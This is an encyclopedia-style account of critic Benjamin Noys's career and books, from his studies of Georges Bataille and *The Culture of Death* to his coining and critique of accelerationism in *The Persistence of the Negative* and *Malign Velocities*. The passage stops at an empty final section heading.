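# Benjamin Noys: the career and books of the critic who named accelerationism

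## Training, Chichester and the books on Bataille and death, 1995 to 2005

Benjamin Noys (born 1969) is a critic and Professor of Critical Theory at the University of Chichester in England. He is best known for naming accelerationism, the view that people should push capitalism, or its technology, further and faster instead of resisting or slowing it. He coined the word as a criticism and has argued against the idea ever since.

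Noys holds a chair in critical theory, the study of culture, philosophy and politics that examines how ideas and art express or resist social power. The name comes from the Frankfurt School, a circle of German Marxists in the 1930s, but English departments now use it for a much wider range of work. Noys writes mostly about continental theory, a mainly French and German tradition of philosophy that includes Jacques Derrida, Gilles Deleuze and Alain Badiou, as well as the Italian Antonio Negri. In Britain, many of these writers' readers were in literature departments, which helps explain why Noys, who writes about Hegel and Marx, teaches on an English degree.

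His staff page, the University of Chichester's *Professor Benjamin Noys*, lists a BSc from Brunel University, then an MA and a DPhil (a doctorate) from Sussex. His doctorate was on the French writer Georges Bataille. Geoffrey Bennington, a translator and close expositor of Derrida, supervised it, as Noys (2000) acknowledges in *Georges Bataille*, and the British Academy funded three years of it. Chichester has employed him since 15 January 2000, according to the University of Chichester's *Accelerated Times?*, a case study written for the 2021 national assessment of university research. He began as a lecturer, and the author note in BooksCloud's *The Culture of Death* still lists him as Lecturer in English at University College Chichester in 2005, the year the college became a university. He was Reader in English, the British rank just below professor, when he spoke in New York in October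 2014, according to the Center for the Humanities' *Benjamin Noys*. He was a professor by the 2021 assessment, but the staff page doesn't give the year of his promotion.

At Chichester, Noys coordinates the MA in English Literature and teaches courses on psychoanalysis, postcolonial writing and critical method. He is a contributing editor of *Angelaki*, a journal of theory, and a corresponding editor of the Marxist journal *Historical Materialism*. He also sits on the advisory board of *Film-Philosophy*.

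The earliest article on Noys's list, "Into the 'Jungle'", appeared in the journal *Popular Music* in 1995. Jungle, a British dance music that producers built from sampled and speeded-up drum breaks, was then only a few years old. Two decades later, his history of accelerationism included techno among its examples. One early article is thin evidence of a plan, but he was writing about fast, machine-made music well before he criticized accelerationism.

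### Base materialism

Bataille (1897–1962) earned his living as a librarian, published erotic novels under pseudonyms, and wrote on art, religion, economics and death without settling in any of those fields. The surrealists expelled him in 1929, and Jean-Paul Sartre later described him as a case for psychoanalysis. After his death, younger French philosophers, including Derrida, wrote essays on him, and readers outside the universities treated him as a prophet of excess. Noys had been reading Bataille since he was an undergraduate. He told Jared Bly, in an interview for the blog of the *Journal of the History of Ideas*, that he was attracted by the mixture of left politics, a philosophy of difference and an unorthodox materialism.

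Bataille developed that materialism, which he called base materialism, in the late 1920s and early 1930s. Conventional materialists hold that the world rests on matter and that ideas are secondary. Bataille objected that this turns matter into another ideal, a clean and orderly foundation that takes the place of God. In his essay on flowers, he points out that people treat a flower as an emblem of ideal love, yet pulling off the petals reveals a scruffy tuft of sexual organs. The flower is noble and sordid at the same time, and the tuft is not a deeper truth about it. This makes it hard to rank the high above the low or, as the conventional materialist does, the low above the high.

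In *Georges Bataille’s Base Materialism*, Noys (1998) explains that base matter in this sense is active and leaves neither side of the opposition as a foundation for the other. He compares base matter with deconstruction, Derrida's way of reading for a "third term" that fits neither half of a philosophical opposition and so unsettles both. He also argues that Bataille influenced Derrida.

Bataille wanted base matter to support a libertarian Marxism that opposed both Stalinism and fascism and criticised the weight Marxists put on production. Noys argued that no political programme could contain base matter, because if it undermines every foundation, it undermines the revolutionary's too. In 1998 he counted this in Bataille's favour, because it destroyed "the promise of liberated spaces" and offered a more disorienting freedom instead. But a theory that unsettles all programmes equally gives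 nobody a reason to choose between them. In his later books, Noys put much harder political questions to the philosophers he read.

Noys's 1997 article "Communicative Unreason" had already set Bataille against Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who located reason in speakers' efforts to reach agreement. The title inverts Habermas's key phrase, "communicative reason". Habermas had attacked Bataille in *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1985). Alberto Toscano, a theorist who edited a volume of Bataille's essays with Noys in 2023, told Bly that the attack was part of a wider German polemic against a Nietzschean "left fascism".

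Noys's 2000 book shows what Bataille has to offer against Habermas. Like Habermas, Bataille thought that language puts people in relation to one another, but he also thought that no speaker ever masters this relation and that it shows each of them to be incomplete. He called this the "principle of insufficiency" and pictured it as a labyrinth with no centre and no exit. On this account, people feel separate and self-sufficient only because their ties to others are too unstable to notice.

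### The case against taming Bataille

Pluto Press published *Georges Bataille: A Critical Introduction* in May 2000. The book covers Bataille's work theme by theme (the image, inner experience, sovereignty, eroticism and economics) and makes one argument throughout about how to read him.

Noys takes the argument from Bataille. In about 1930 Bataille drafted an open letter on the Marquis de Sade, the eighteenth-century aristocrat whose novels of sexual cruelty the surrealists had recently rediscovered. Bataille thought the surrealists, who admired Sade, understood him less well than the readers who rejected him in disgust, because Sade set out to provoke indignation and the surrealists had turned him into literature. He argued that both groups end up expelling Sade as a foreign body, though the admirers first swallow him and enjoy the thrill.

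Noys applies this to Bataille's own readers. Sartre's diagnosis was one rejection, and André Breton, the leader of the surrealists, made another when he called Bataille an "excrement-philosopher". Appropriation has taken more forms. Publishers now sell Bataille's once clandestine novels as modern classics. Historians of ideas reduce the rest of his work to footnotes on poststructuralism, the French thought from the 1960s onward that denied language and society any fixed centre. The psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan drew on Bataille for his concept of *jouissance*, a shattering enjoyment beyond pleasure, without mentioning him.

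Noys uses the afterword Bataille added to his novel *Story of the Eye* (1928) as evidence against other readers, who explain Bataille's books by his life. The afterword seems to trace the novel's obscenities to Bataille's childhood memories of his syphilitic father, but a closer reading shows that writing the novel brought up those memories and also deformed them. A biographer who uses the childhood to explain the book therefore has the order of events wrong.

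Noys's alternative is clearest in his treatment of a photograph. *Documents*, the journal that Bataille helped to found in 1929, printed a picture of a provincial wedding party of 1905, lined up in two stiff rows in front of a shop. Bataille found this conventional picture both laughable and hideous, and on Noys's reading the disturbance was already in it. Bataille saw in it a promise that one generation will follow another, presented as human nature, but the rigid rows also showed how much force it takes to hold the arrangement together. The couple therefore stand for both civilisation and everything it has to hold down, which is why Bataille could describe them as "monsters breeding incompatibles". Noys points out that Freud was making a similar case about repression in *Civilization and Its Discontents* at almost the same time.

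This is persuasive as a reading but harder to use as a general rule. Michael Richardson had tried to draw a social theory from Bataille, which Noys calls a misreading because, he argues, Bataille pushed the concept of human nature until it broke down. Noys may be right, but by this standard almost anyone who puts Bataille to a definite use has tamed him, and it isn't obvious that Noys's own book is an exception. He grants that an introduction has to "negotiate" with whatever in Bataille resists assimilation, but his opening chapter offers no test for telling a successful negotiation from a polite appropriation. Pluto Press advertises the book, *Georges Bataille*, as the first clear introductory reading in English.

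The reviews that the publisher chose to quote are warm, with *The Philosopher* calling the book "the most systematic work yet in English on Bataille". A more searching objection comes from Noys's own later remarks. In the 1930s Bataille had helped to found Counter-Attack, a group that tried to turn the popular energies aroused by fascism against fascism, and critics have used this against him ever since. In 2000 Noys dismissed the charge as a by-product of quarrels over literary theory. He also treated Nietzsche as a resource that Bataille needed in his struggle with Hegel.

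More than two decades later he told Bly that Bataille's picture of Nietzsche as a thinker beyond politics does "not stand up to extended scrutiny", and he cited the Italian Marxist Domenico Losurdo, who read Nietzsche as a political reactionary from start to finish. Noys now finds a serious political blind spot in the writer he once defended, though this criticism falls far short of calling Bataille a fascist. He describes his work since the early studies as "a more critical path".

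### The Culture of Death

A passage in the Bataille book leads to Noys's next book. *Documents* also printed Eli Lotar's photographs of the slaughterhouses at La Villette in Paris, including one of severed animal legs standing in a row against a wall. Bataille remarked that modern people shun the slaughterhouse as if it carried plague. Noys adds that hiding the killing does not reduce it. Slaughter becomes a technical operation carried out of sight, and he suggests that this change helped make possible the mass killing of human beings in the twentieth century.

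Five years later Noys made this the subject of a book, *The Culture of Death* (2005). He argues that Western culture has always been obsessed with death, but that death has now taken on a new and anonymous form. War in the twentieth century produced corpses on an industrial scale, and the new century opened with global terrorism and the fear that death might come at any time and in any place. Much of his argument depends on pairing this panic with an apathy towards science and institutional politics, because frightened people who expect nothing from their institutions put up little resistance when medical and political authorities take over decisions about their bodies and lives. As a result, he says, modern people are "exposed to death". He traces this exposure through time, space, politics, bioethics and transgression, then asks how anyone might resist it.

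The thesis challenges the French historian Philippe Ariès's account of a thousand years of Western attitudes to death. Ariès divided them into stages, from the "tamed death" of the Middle Ages, when the dying man presided over a public deathbed, to the "forbidden death" of the twentieth century, when medicine replaced religion and dying disappeared from view. Jacobsen (2016) describes the scheme in *Spectacular Death* and notes how thoroughly it has dominated research. Noys thought the idea of a taboo on death had become a cliché that missed much of what was happening, and that the taboo was coming to an end.

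The prison camps of the "war on terror" are the plainest example of what Noys means by exposure. He describes them as far-flung places that suspend all human rights, which would have reminded most readers in 2005 of Guantánamo Bay. A prisoner there may not be about to die, but no court or law protects him from his captors, so his survival depends on their decision. The idea is close to that of the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben, who took from Roman law the figure of *homo sacer*, a person whom anyone may kill without committing murder. For Agamben, sovereign power shows itself in the ability to abandon someone to that condition.

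The camp supports the thesis better than the hospital does. The book groups "techno-medical" and political powers together, and doctors can take decisions away from patients. But patients usually have relatives, lawyers and a right of complaint, and the absence of these protections defines the camp. Anyone who applies one concept to both places has to explain this difference in detail, or the hospital will seem more sinister than it is and the camp more ordinary.

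The taboo on death may not have gone, either. The sociologist Jacobsen agrees that Ariès's last stage no longer fits and proposes a further one, "spectacular death", in which dying and mourning have become things to watch. But he finds only a partial reversal, with death somewhere between liberation and denial.

If Noys was right about the taboo, his conclusion is a problem for Bataille's idea of transgression as the violent breaking of a prohibition. Lotar's photographs were powerful because respectable people did not look at such things. Once the prohibition weakens, an image of death may disturb nobody, or may only add to the general panic.

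Noys's shorter pieces from these years mostly cover the same subjects as his books. "Time of Death" appeared in *Angelaki* in 2002, and the first chapter of the 2005 book has almost the same title. Another 2002 article discussed fascism in David Britton's novel *Lord Horror*, and a 2005 article discussed Bataille and the limits of therapy. The exception is a 2003 essay on Alain Badiou's *Ethics*, in which Noys turned from Bataille's generation to argue with living philosophers.

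## Naming accelerationism and defending negation, 2008 to 2011

Noys's arguments with living philosophers soon led him to the term "accelerationism", for which he is best known. On 20 October 2008, five weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, he published a short post called *Accelerationism* on his blog, No Useless Leniency. He wrote that he had coined the term, unless someone else had proposed it without his knowledge.

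He was answering another blogger, Alex Williams of Splintering Bone Ashes, who later co-wrote the left accelerationist manifesto of 2013. The argument had started with pop music. Bloggers were using Derrida's word "hauntology" for records full of old samples that seemed to mourn a lost future. In a post called "Against Hauntology", Williams proposed two alternatives to mourning. Musicians could speed up the turnover of fashions until the system collapsed, or they could follow Badiou and look for neglected places where something new might begin. Noys preferred Badiou's route. In a later post Williams firmly chose collapse, and Noys named that position accelerationism.

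Noys summed up the accelerationist strategy as "the worse the better", a version of *la politique du pire* (the politics of the worst). The reasoning was that if capitalism produces the forces that dissolve it, radicals should make it more extreme and look for rebels at its centre instead of its margins.

His examples are an odd mix. The playwright Bertolt Brecht praised behaviourist psychology as progressive, even though its purpose was to influence buyers, because the path it opened led "over the dead body of capitalism". The critic Roland Barthes wrote in 1973 that the only escape from the alienation of present-day society was "to retreat ahead of it". In *The Exploit* (2007), a book on networks, Alexander Galloway and Eugene Thacker told readers to push through to the other side instead of dragging their heels. The three passages share an attitude, but it would be hard to derive a political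 programme from them.

Noys felt the attraction himself. He remembered the shock of early Detroit techno, whose producers turned away from the "humanism" of Motown and imitated the robots on Ford's assembly lines, which had helped to ruin the city. But accelerationism as a political strategy made him "more than a little nervous", and he ended the post with Walter Benjamin's image of revolution as an emergency brake.

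### Where the word came from

Noys used the word in the post before his 2010 book, though many accounts date it to the book. The chronology on Monoskop, a wiki for art and theory, also lists the post first. The post helps to explain the confusion, because Noys defines the word there by quoting himself, and almost the same sentences appear in the book. He must therefore have drafted the passage by October 2008.

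Roger Zelazny had used the word before Noys, in his science-fiction novel *Lord of Light* (1967). In it, the rulers of a colonised planet pose as Hindu gods and keep their descendants in ignorance. Their opponents, the accelerationists, want to share the gods' knowledge and powers with everyone. Willems (2014), in *Every Which Way but Loose*, quotes the reasoning: once every man is like a god, "there would no longer be any gods, only men". None of these accelerationists hopes that things will get worse first.

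Noys later acknowledged that he had read the novel and that the term occurs in it, adding that the unconscious "works in mysterious ways", a remark Willems also quotes. This fits the hedge in the 2008 post. He gave the word his own meaning, but he most likely remembered the word itself from the novel and forgot where he had read it.

### Affirmationism

*The Persistence of the Negative* (Noys, 2010) made accelerationism one part of a larger argument about continental theory. Its main target was a habit Noys called affirmationism. Badiou had coined the term to describe his own position favourably, and Noys turned it into a criticism.

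The book opens with Badiou and Negri, who seem like opposites but both begin by affirming something positive and productive, and both distrust negation as either out of date or merely destructive. Badiou, an austere Platonist, thinks radical politics depends on rare events to which people then bind themselves, while Negri, a joyful follower of Spinoza, thinks the creative power of ordinary people is at work everywhere, all the time. Noys also found a "low" affirmationism among historians and social scientists, who rejected high theory as too abstract but celebrated complexity and material detail in much the same spirit.

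Noys sympathised with the philosophers' wish to resist capitalism, but he objected that businesses also prize novelty, creativity and production. A radical who bases resistance on creative power will therefore struggle to say how it differs from what employers already want.

### Three French books

Noys traces accelerationism to France after May 1968, when a student revolt and a general strike shook the government and then subsided. Many on the left blamed the lack of a disciplined party. Others wanted freedom from all discipline, including the party's, and three books of the 1970s took this desire to an extreme. Marx had written in the third volume of *Capital* that "the real barrier of capitalist production is capital itself", meaning that the pursuit of profit creates its own obstacles. Noys reads each of the three books as turning this diagnosis into a strategy of driving capitalism through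 that barrier.

In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari describe capitalism as a process of "deterritorialisation", which loosens people, goods and desires from their traditional places. But capitalism always ties them down again, above all in the family. Deleuze and Guattari think the loosening stops too soon, so the revolutionary should "accelerate the process", a phrase they took from Nietzsche. Their hero is the schizophrenic, a figure for desire without fixed limits rather than a psychiatric patient.

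Jean-François Lyotard's *Libidinal Economy* (1974), which Noys had called "the book of accelerationism" in his post, goes further. Deleuze and Guattari still hoped for someone who would exceed capitalism, but Lyotard denied that there was anywhere outside it, because desire already runs through wages, prices and factories. In his most notorious passage, he claims that nineteenth-century English workers enjoyed the destruction of their own bodies in the mines and foundries. If so, the Marxist idea of alienation fails, since the worker has no truer self for capital to take away. Noys treats the passage as the frankest statement of what accelerationism commits a person to. Lyotard later called the work his "evil book".

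Jean Baudrillard is harder to classify. In *Symbolic Exchange and Death* (1976) and a short book the next year, he argued that talk of liberated, flowing desire only copied the circulation of money. This criticized accelerationism decades before Noys named it. But Baudrillard also looked for a point at which the system would reverse and destroy itself, and he found it in death and in forms of "symbolic exchange" that cancel economic value. Noys calls this "negative accelerationism" because Baudrillard, too, waits for capitalism to reach its extreme. The label is a stretch, since Baudrillard did not want the market to move faster, but he does rely on capitalism to end itself.

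Noys's chief objection to all three is that the further these writers went, the less they could say about who would carry out their politics, until the only actor left was capital. "Where are the schizophrenics?" he asks. He compares these writers with the socialists before 1914 who believed history would lead to socialism by itself.

Their timing was also unlucky. They attacked the regulated welfare capitalism of the post-war decades just as governments were beginning to dismantle it, and their criticism lost its target as markets became freer. By 1980 Deleuze and Guattari were recommending an "art of dosages" and warning against overdose. Lyotard retreated to Kant and the moral law.

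Xenogothic's *Nowhere Fast*, an essay on a blog that has followed these debates closely, offers a rival history in which accelerationism began much later, with bloggers in the late 2000s who wanted to know why the 2008 crash had discredited capitalism without producing anything to replace it. In a comment printed in Xenogothic's *Badiou/Acc* (2021), Ed Berger adds that later readers projected the "accelerationist moment" back onto the 1970s.

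Noys had partly anticipated this. He borrows Freud's idea of deferred action, in which an early event becomes a trauma only when a later one reactivates it, and says that the 1970s became the "primal scene" of affirmationism in this way. The 2010 book also discusses the financial crisis at some length. But in a 2013 interview quoted by Monoskop, he said accelerationism "originates as an explicit theory in the early 1970s". "Explicit" is too strong, because the three books were rivals, none of them used the name, and one attacked the idea. The bloggers have the better claim to have started a movement, though many of its ideas were thirty-five years old.

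The two sides knew each other well. In his acknowledgements, Noys thanks Williams and Nick Srnicek, who wrote the manifesto together, and the critic Mark Fisher. All four spoke at a symposium on accelerationism at Goldsmiths in London on 14 September 2010, the same month the book was published, according to Monoskop.

### Reading Negri

In each of the five main chapters of *The Persistence of the Negative*, Noys takes one thinker and looks for moments of negation that the thinker needs but plays down. He calls Derrida, who is often accused of endless delay, a "weak" affirmationist because Derrida holds that every refusal depends on an earlier "yes". Deleuze is the central case. Bruno Latour, a sociologist with no radical politics, represents low affirmationism, since his picture of society as a dense network discourages anyone from trying to break with it. Badiou comes last because he at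 least sees that there is a "crisis of the negative", though he still ranks destruction below construction.

The chapter on Negri shows the method best. Negri distinguishes constituted power, the power of existing states and laws, from constituent power, the power of people to create a political order, which becomes visible in revolutions. He treats constituent power as the source of everything else, whereas lawyers and officials treat it as a brief emergency. He followed the model of the Italian Marxist Mario Tronti, who argued in 1964 that workers' struggles come first and that capital adapts to them.

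Tronti still described two opposing forces, workers and capital. Noys reads Negri as keeping only one, the "multitude", Negri's name for the many people who work and create together. On this reading, the state has no power of its own and is only the limit the multitude meets when it fails to use its full strength. Negri compares this to Augustine's view that evil is a mere absence of good, though he thinks Augustine still allowed evil too much power of its own.

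Negri then adds an idea from Marx, "real subsumption", in which capital remakes work from within instead of taking over old ways of working. With Michael Hardt, his co-author on *Empire* (2000), he extends this to the whole of life, including care, feeling and communication. Negri concludes that if capital now depends on everything people do, they can resist it anywhere. Noys again recognises the politics of the worst in the idea that the more completely capital dominates, the greater the promise of communism.

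As a result, Noys argues, Negri can no longer tell the multitude's achievements from capital's. If every capitalist arrangement expresses the power of the multitude, then whatever exists is already a partial victory, and nobody has a reason to act in one place rather than another. Noys cites Negri's writing on art, where Negri was encouraged that ordinary people now had cameras and could film police violence. Noys grants that such images have some force, but points out that large media companies still control most of what people see, and that watching a failed protest may leave the viewer more passive.

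Noys does not reject Negri outright. He wants to recover the sabotage and refusal of work that Negri wrote about in the 1970s, which are plain acts of negation.

### What Noys means by negativity

Noys treats negativity as a practice in which people interrupt or destroy an existing arrangement from inside it, not as a rival theory of what the world is ultimately made of. He also separates it from the sadder tradition, which he associates with Theodor Adorno, that finds resistance in human weakness and suffering, because he can't see how weakness would turn into strength. He prefers to speak of "agency" and, following the geographer David Harvey, of finding "leverage points within the system".

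Most of what people have to negate is abstract, Noys argues. He relies on the Marxist idea of real abstraction, in which an abstraction such as the value of a commodity exists in what people do and not just in their heads. A family that loses its house because of a repackaged mortgage suffers the effects of something nobody can see or touch. It is therefore no use appealing to a solid reality underneath the financial figures, such as honest productive labour, because the figures already organise that labour.

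His most concrete proposal, in the conclusion, is surprisingly moderate. He takes up the *katechon*, a figure in the New Testament who holds back the Antichrist, and applies the name to institutions that hold back the market. His example is Britain's National Health Service. He calls it "hardly a revolutionary measure", but it lets people experience something they need and do not have to buy. The American critic Fredric Jameson had argued that the left should defend the welfare state because its inevitable failure would teach people a lesson. Noys finds this cynical and wants to defend what remains of the welfare state in earnest.

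Knox Peden's *The better half*, in *Radical Philosophy*, praised the book for making it obvious that people who affirm the present uncritically also prolong it. Peden was less happy with Noys's remedy, a "ruptural preservation" of past struggles and their gains, because he could not see how anyone preserves a negation without affirming it. The health service, for example, may once have been a blow against the market, but the people who defend it today are defending a large and positive institution. Noys could reply, correctly, that it still restrains the market, but then he would be disagreeing with the affirmationists about which things to affirm.

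Peden's other objection concerns real abstraction. Noys says that critics should treat capitalism as "an ontological, metaphysical and philosophical form", and Peden asks why they must think about capitalism on its own terms. Peden would rather show how flimsy the abstractions are. He also remarks that, although the book talks a lot about capital, it really shows how theorists make people passive. This fairly describes the five chapters, in which Noys examines philosophers far more closely than he does banks or workplaces.

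Brits (2010), in *Benjamin Noys, The Persistence of the Negative*, noticed a split between the chapters. Noys seems to pick easy targets in Latour and Negri, who affirm openly, and simply criticises the results. In the chapters on Derrida and Badiou, which Brits thought much stronger, he patiently examines the places where negation appears and then disappears. She asked whether criticising affirmationism and practising negation are the same activity. Noys had admitted that his "affirmationist bloc" involved some caricature. The category is so broad, including both Derrida, who is famous for hesitation, and Slavoj Žižek, who starts from negativity, that it explains less about each thinker.

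### Communization and its Discontents

Near the end of *The Persistence of the Negative*, Noys quotes Malcolm Bull, who thought that radicals have plenty of proposals but no answer to the question "who is going to make it happen?" Noys put the same question to a different group of radicals in his next book, the edited collection *Communization and its Discontents* (Noys, 2011). It brought together writers from inside and outside a current that had grown out of the French far left around 1970. Minor Compositions published it on 30 November 2011, during the Occupy protests.

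Communization is the idea that a revolution must abolish wages, money and the state at once. Orthodox Marxists had expected workers to take power first, then build communism through a long socialist stage. Communizers reject this transition, partly because in the Soviet Union and elsewhere it produced new states that ruled over workers. Noys's introduction, "The Fabric of Struggles", which a website reposted as *Introduction to 'Communization and its discontents'* (2012), shows how much people who use the word disagree.

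The insurrectionary wing gathered around the French journal *Tiqqun* and the related Invisible Committee. Its members want to live communism now, in communes, squats and other spaces that capitalism has failed to fill. Théorie Communiste, a French group, and Endnotes, an English-language journal, think this naive and often moralistic. They argue that capitalism leaves no space outside itself in which to build an alternative, and that communism can begin only during a revolution. The wings also differ over who will act. *Tiqqun* imagined militants who escape every social identity. Théorie Communiste and Endnotes still speak of the "proletariat", but Noys explains that they mean a class that can win only by abolishing itself.

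Théorie Communiste supports this with a history. Capital first took over existing work without changing how it was done, so peasants farmed as before but now had to sell their crops. Then it rebuilt work around machines and factories, and a proud workers' movement grew up with its own unions and parties. The group calls that movement's politics "programmatism", because the workers meant to take over production and run it. By the 1970s many workers wanted to leave the factory rather than run it, and the programme lost its support. Endnotes accepts that the old politics is finished but finds the division into periods too crude. Two other writers in the current, Gilles Dauvé and Karl Nesic, reject the periods and hold that communization has been possible for as long as capitalism has existed.

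Noys raised three difficulties. The old workers' movement had declined, and more than twenty years after the fall of the communist states he could see nothing replacing it. If capital had reshaped the whole of life, it was unclear who still had the strength or the room to fight it. Scattered revolts would have to join up across the world, since a global system can outlast a local commune. Théorie Communiste had considered the problem of coordination and answered, "We do not know", adding only that class struggle is often inventive. Noys found this unsatisfactory. He thought that without a fuller answer, communizers would end up either celebrating brief moments of revolt or promising a total revolution they could not describe.

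He presents the collection as posing these problems without an agreed answer, and activists seem to have found that useful. Robby Herbst of the *Journal of Aesthetics & Protest*, whom the publisher quotes, recommended it as a primer on debates he had followed through Occupy and the University of California protests. Academic notice came later, when Diamanti (2015) reviewed the collection in the journal *Criticism* under the title *Communizing Currents*.

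In his introduction, Noys credits the communizers with posing the problem of revolution sharply, but he doesn't mention the health service or say what they should do about hospitals. A year earlier he had defended public institutions, many of them state-run, as brakes on the market. Communizers want to abolish the state all at once, and Théorie Communiste counts social welfare among the arrangements that drew workers' struggles into capitalism.

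## Malign Velocities and the dispute over it, 2013 to 2017

On 14 May 2013 the website Critical Legal Thinking published *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* by the left-wing writers Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek. They dismissed the communes and squats that divided the communizers as small, temporary refuges from a worldwide system. They also took "accelerationism", Noys's critical label, as the name of their own political programme.

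Williams and Srnicek started from the weakness of the left. Climate breakdown threatened everyone, and governments had answered the financial crisis with austerity and privatisation. Yet the left mostly offered a return to post-war economics or what they called "folk politics", a mixture of localism, direct action and suspicion of hierarchy. They argued that marches and assemblies can become a comforting substitute for winning. This argument persuaded even some of their critics. Turner (2016), in *On Accelerationism*, grants that the Occupy protesters changed public debate with their slogan about the 99 percent, but asks which members of Congress owed Occupy anything, when so many were indebted to the conservative Tea Party.

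They wanted large-scale planning instead. Capitalism, in their view, had begun to hold technology back. Companies fought over patents and sold slightly better gadgets, while the three-hour working day that John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 never came. They therefore wanted the left to take over the existing networks of production, finance and logistics and put them to common use. One precedent was Cybersyn, a computer system for managing the economy that Chile's socialist government partly built in the early 1970s. They also wanted a left-wing counterpart to the Mont Pelerin Society, the network of economists who had prepared the ground for free-market policies. They denied being techno-utopians, because they thought technology could help people win social conflicts but would never settle them by itself.

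Williams and Srnicek did not want capitalism to become harsher, so their position was not "the worse the better", Noys's 2008 summary of accelerationism. They criticised the philosopher Nick Land for confusing speed with acceleration. On their account, capitalism moves fast but always within the same limits, whereas real acceleration would be "navigational" and let people explore other directions. So by the time Noys published a book on the subject, "accelerationism" referred to two quite different positions, and a good argument against one might not apply to the other.

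### Work and the machine

Noys published *Malign Velocities* in 2014 as a short volume with Zero Books, a publisher of theory for general readers. He traces the book's core idea to the early 1990s, when he was writing his thesis on Bataille and came across Land's work. Land celebrated the market in the vocabulary of Deleuze and Guattari. Noys, who was also reading about the New Right, called the combination "Deleuzian Thatcherism", so his criticism is much older than the word accelerationism.

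Noys organised *Malign Velocities* as a series of cases connected by the theme of work, rather than as a continuous history. Marx called capital a "moving contradiction" because it measures wealth by labour time while constantly pressing to reduce that time. People have to work to live, but employers keep looking for ways to do without them. Noys argues that accelerationists respond to this misery by imagining a worker so fused with the machine that the pain becomes a kind of ecstasy. He treats the fantasy as a symptom that reflects something real about how work feels, though it fails as a strategy.

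Noys begins with the Italian Futurists. In 1909 their leader, F. T. Marinetti, declared a roaring car more beautiful than a famous Greek statue and praised war as the world's only hygiene. Many Futurists later supported fascism, though Noys says he does not want to use this to condemn accelerationism in advance. He is more interested in Marinetti's hope that younger and stronger men would one day throw his generation in the wastebasket. Noys sees this as reflecting the experience of factory workers, whom employers replace when their bodies wear out. The English artist Wyndham Lewis was less excited about machines and told Marinetti that England had had them for years.

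### Gastev

Aleksei Gastev (1882–1939) is the most interesting case because he tried to put the idea into practice. He was a schoolteacher's son who worked as a lathe operator, metalworker and tram repairman, and wrote poems about factories. In "Factory Whistles" (1913), the crowd falls into step with an "iron tempo" and becomes the breath of the machines. In a fantasy he wrote in exile before the revolution, an express train crosses a future Siberia full of factories, and people have melted the Arctic ice cap.

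The Bolsheviks took power in a ruined country with few modern machines, so they had to get more out of human labour. The American engineer Frederick Taylor's "scientific management" broke each job into small units to make it more efficient. Lenin condemned it in 1913 as enslavement to the machine, but by 1918 he thought socialists could use it to shorten working hours and give workers time for politics. Gastev gave up poetry and in August 1920 founded the Central Institute of Labour to develop such methods. He looked forward to workers without personality, whom planners could identify by letters and numbers and whose condition would show on a gauge instead of in screams or laughter. Yevgeny Zamyatin made this numbering part of the dystopia in his novel *We*.

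Noys does not treat Gastev simply as a forerunner of Stalin. Gastev wanted to reduce accidents and wasted effort through rational control of each task. Stalin's first five-year plan, launched in 1928, relied by contrast on "storming", frantic bursts of work to meet a deadline. Soviet managers had little reason to save labour, since the state guaranteed employment and the managers needed spare workers for the next rush. Andrei Platonov depicted this frantic work in his novel *The Foundation Pit*, in which a bear employed at a village forge hammers so furiously that he threatens to ruin the iron.

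Gastev tried unsuccessfully to conform. In 1938 the authorities closed his institute, arrested him on 8 September and charged him with "counter-revolutionary terrorist activity". They sentenced him to death on 14 April 1939 and shot him the next day.

His story suggests that a method of saving labour does little for workers who have no say in how their managers use it. It doesn't prove the broader claim that merging workers with machines must fail, since he never had the machines he dreamed of and a dictatorship destroyed his institute.

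### The end of fantasy

In 1919 the psychoanalyst Victor Tausk described patients who believed that a mysterious machine controlled their thoughts and bodies. One, a former philosophy student he called Natalija A., said that a past suitor operated a machine shaped like her body. Tausk thought that she had become estranged from her body and projected it outwards as a persecutor. Deleuze and Guattari rejected this explanation because they held that desire really is a kind of machinery that produces the world, and that a machine is never only a symbol.

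Noys accepts part of their complaint about psychoanalysis but stays closer to Tausk. He argues that people who claim to have left fantasy behind and plugged themselves into real forces are having "a fantasy of the end of fantasy". They leave out the fear, and the friction between a living body and a machine. Noys takes his bleakest picture of such a union from Thomas Pynchon's novel *Gravity's Rainbow* (1973), in which a German officer seals his young lover into a V-2 rocket. The lover becomes part of the weapon but cannot steer it.

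Land and his allies in the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), a group formed at Warwick University in 1995, wrote as if the union had already begun. They mixed philosophy with science fiction and the language of rave culture. Land wanted the market to dissolve the state, society and finally the human being, until extinction "becomes accessible as a dance floor". He drew on the historian Fernand Braudel, who had argued that markets and capitalism are opposed because capitalists build monopolies. Land applied Braudel's praise of markets to vast computerised forces that nobody controls, though Braudel had favoured local, face-to-face markets.

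Much of Noys's answer is economic. He argues that returns on investment had been declining since the 1970s and that the system had shifted heavily into debt. Computers and finance moved very quickly, which made capitalism look dynamic while the underlying economy slowed, and Land mistook this appearance for reality. Radical Black workers in Detroit had made a similar point in the 1970s, when they said that much of the car companies' "automation" was only a faster assembly line. Noys's argument is a strong reply to Land's picture of the 1990s, but it depends on the figures for one period, and he would have to make the case again if growth rose sharply.

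### Worse conditions and better politics

After the crash of 2008, some radicals again hoped that a crisis would bring about the change they wanted. The Italian theorist Franco "Bifo" Berardi thought capitalism was giving way under the productive power of networked mental labour, and Negri declared that no New Deal was possible. Noys shares their opposition to austerity but not their confidence. He points out that Marx supported workers who fought for a shorter day, and never wished for worse factories to force them to revolt.

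Noys also uses evidence from outside philosophy, drawing on Franco Barchiesi's study of workers in South Africa after apartheid. Full citizenship there depended on having a job, but jobs often did not pay enough to live on. Noys uses the study to argue that people in this position are as likely to turn on immigrants and welfare claimants as to organise together. This is more persuasive than another reading of Negri because it concerns how hardship affects people's politics, rather than how theorists hope it will.

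The last version of the idea, which Noys calls "terminal" or negative accelerationism, is the search for a new beginning in waste and collapse. His examples are Bataille's writing of the 1930s and Jean-Luc Godard's film *Weekend* (1967), with its endless traffic jam and cannibal revolutionaries as murderous as the bourgeoisie they eat. Noys had once admired Bataille for describing a kind of matter that no system could absorb. Now he worries that capitalism also thrives on excess and waste, and that Bataille risked making destruction into another form of production. He still credits Bataille with seeing how suddenly production can turn into ruin, but he defends him much more cautiously than he did in 2000.

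### The emergency brake

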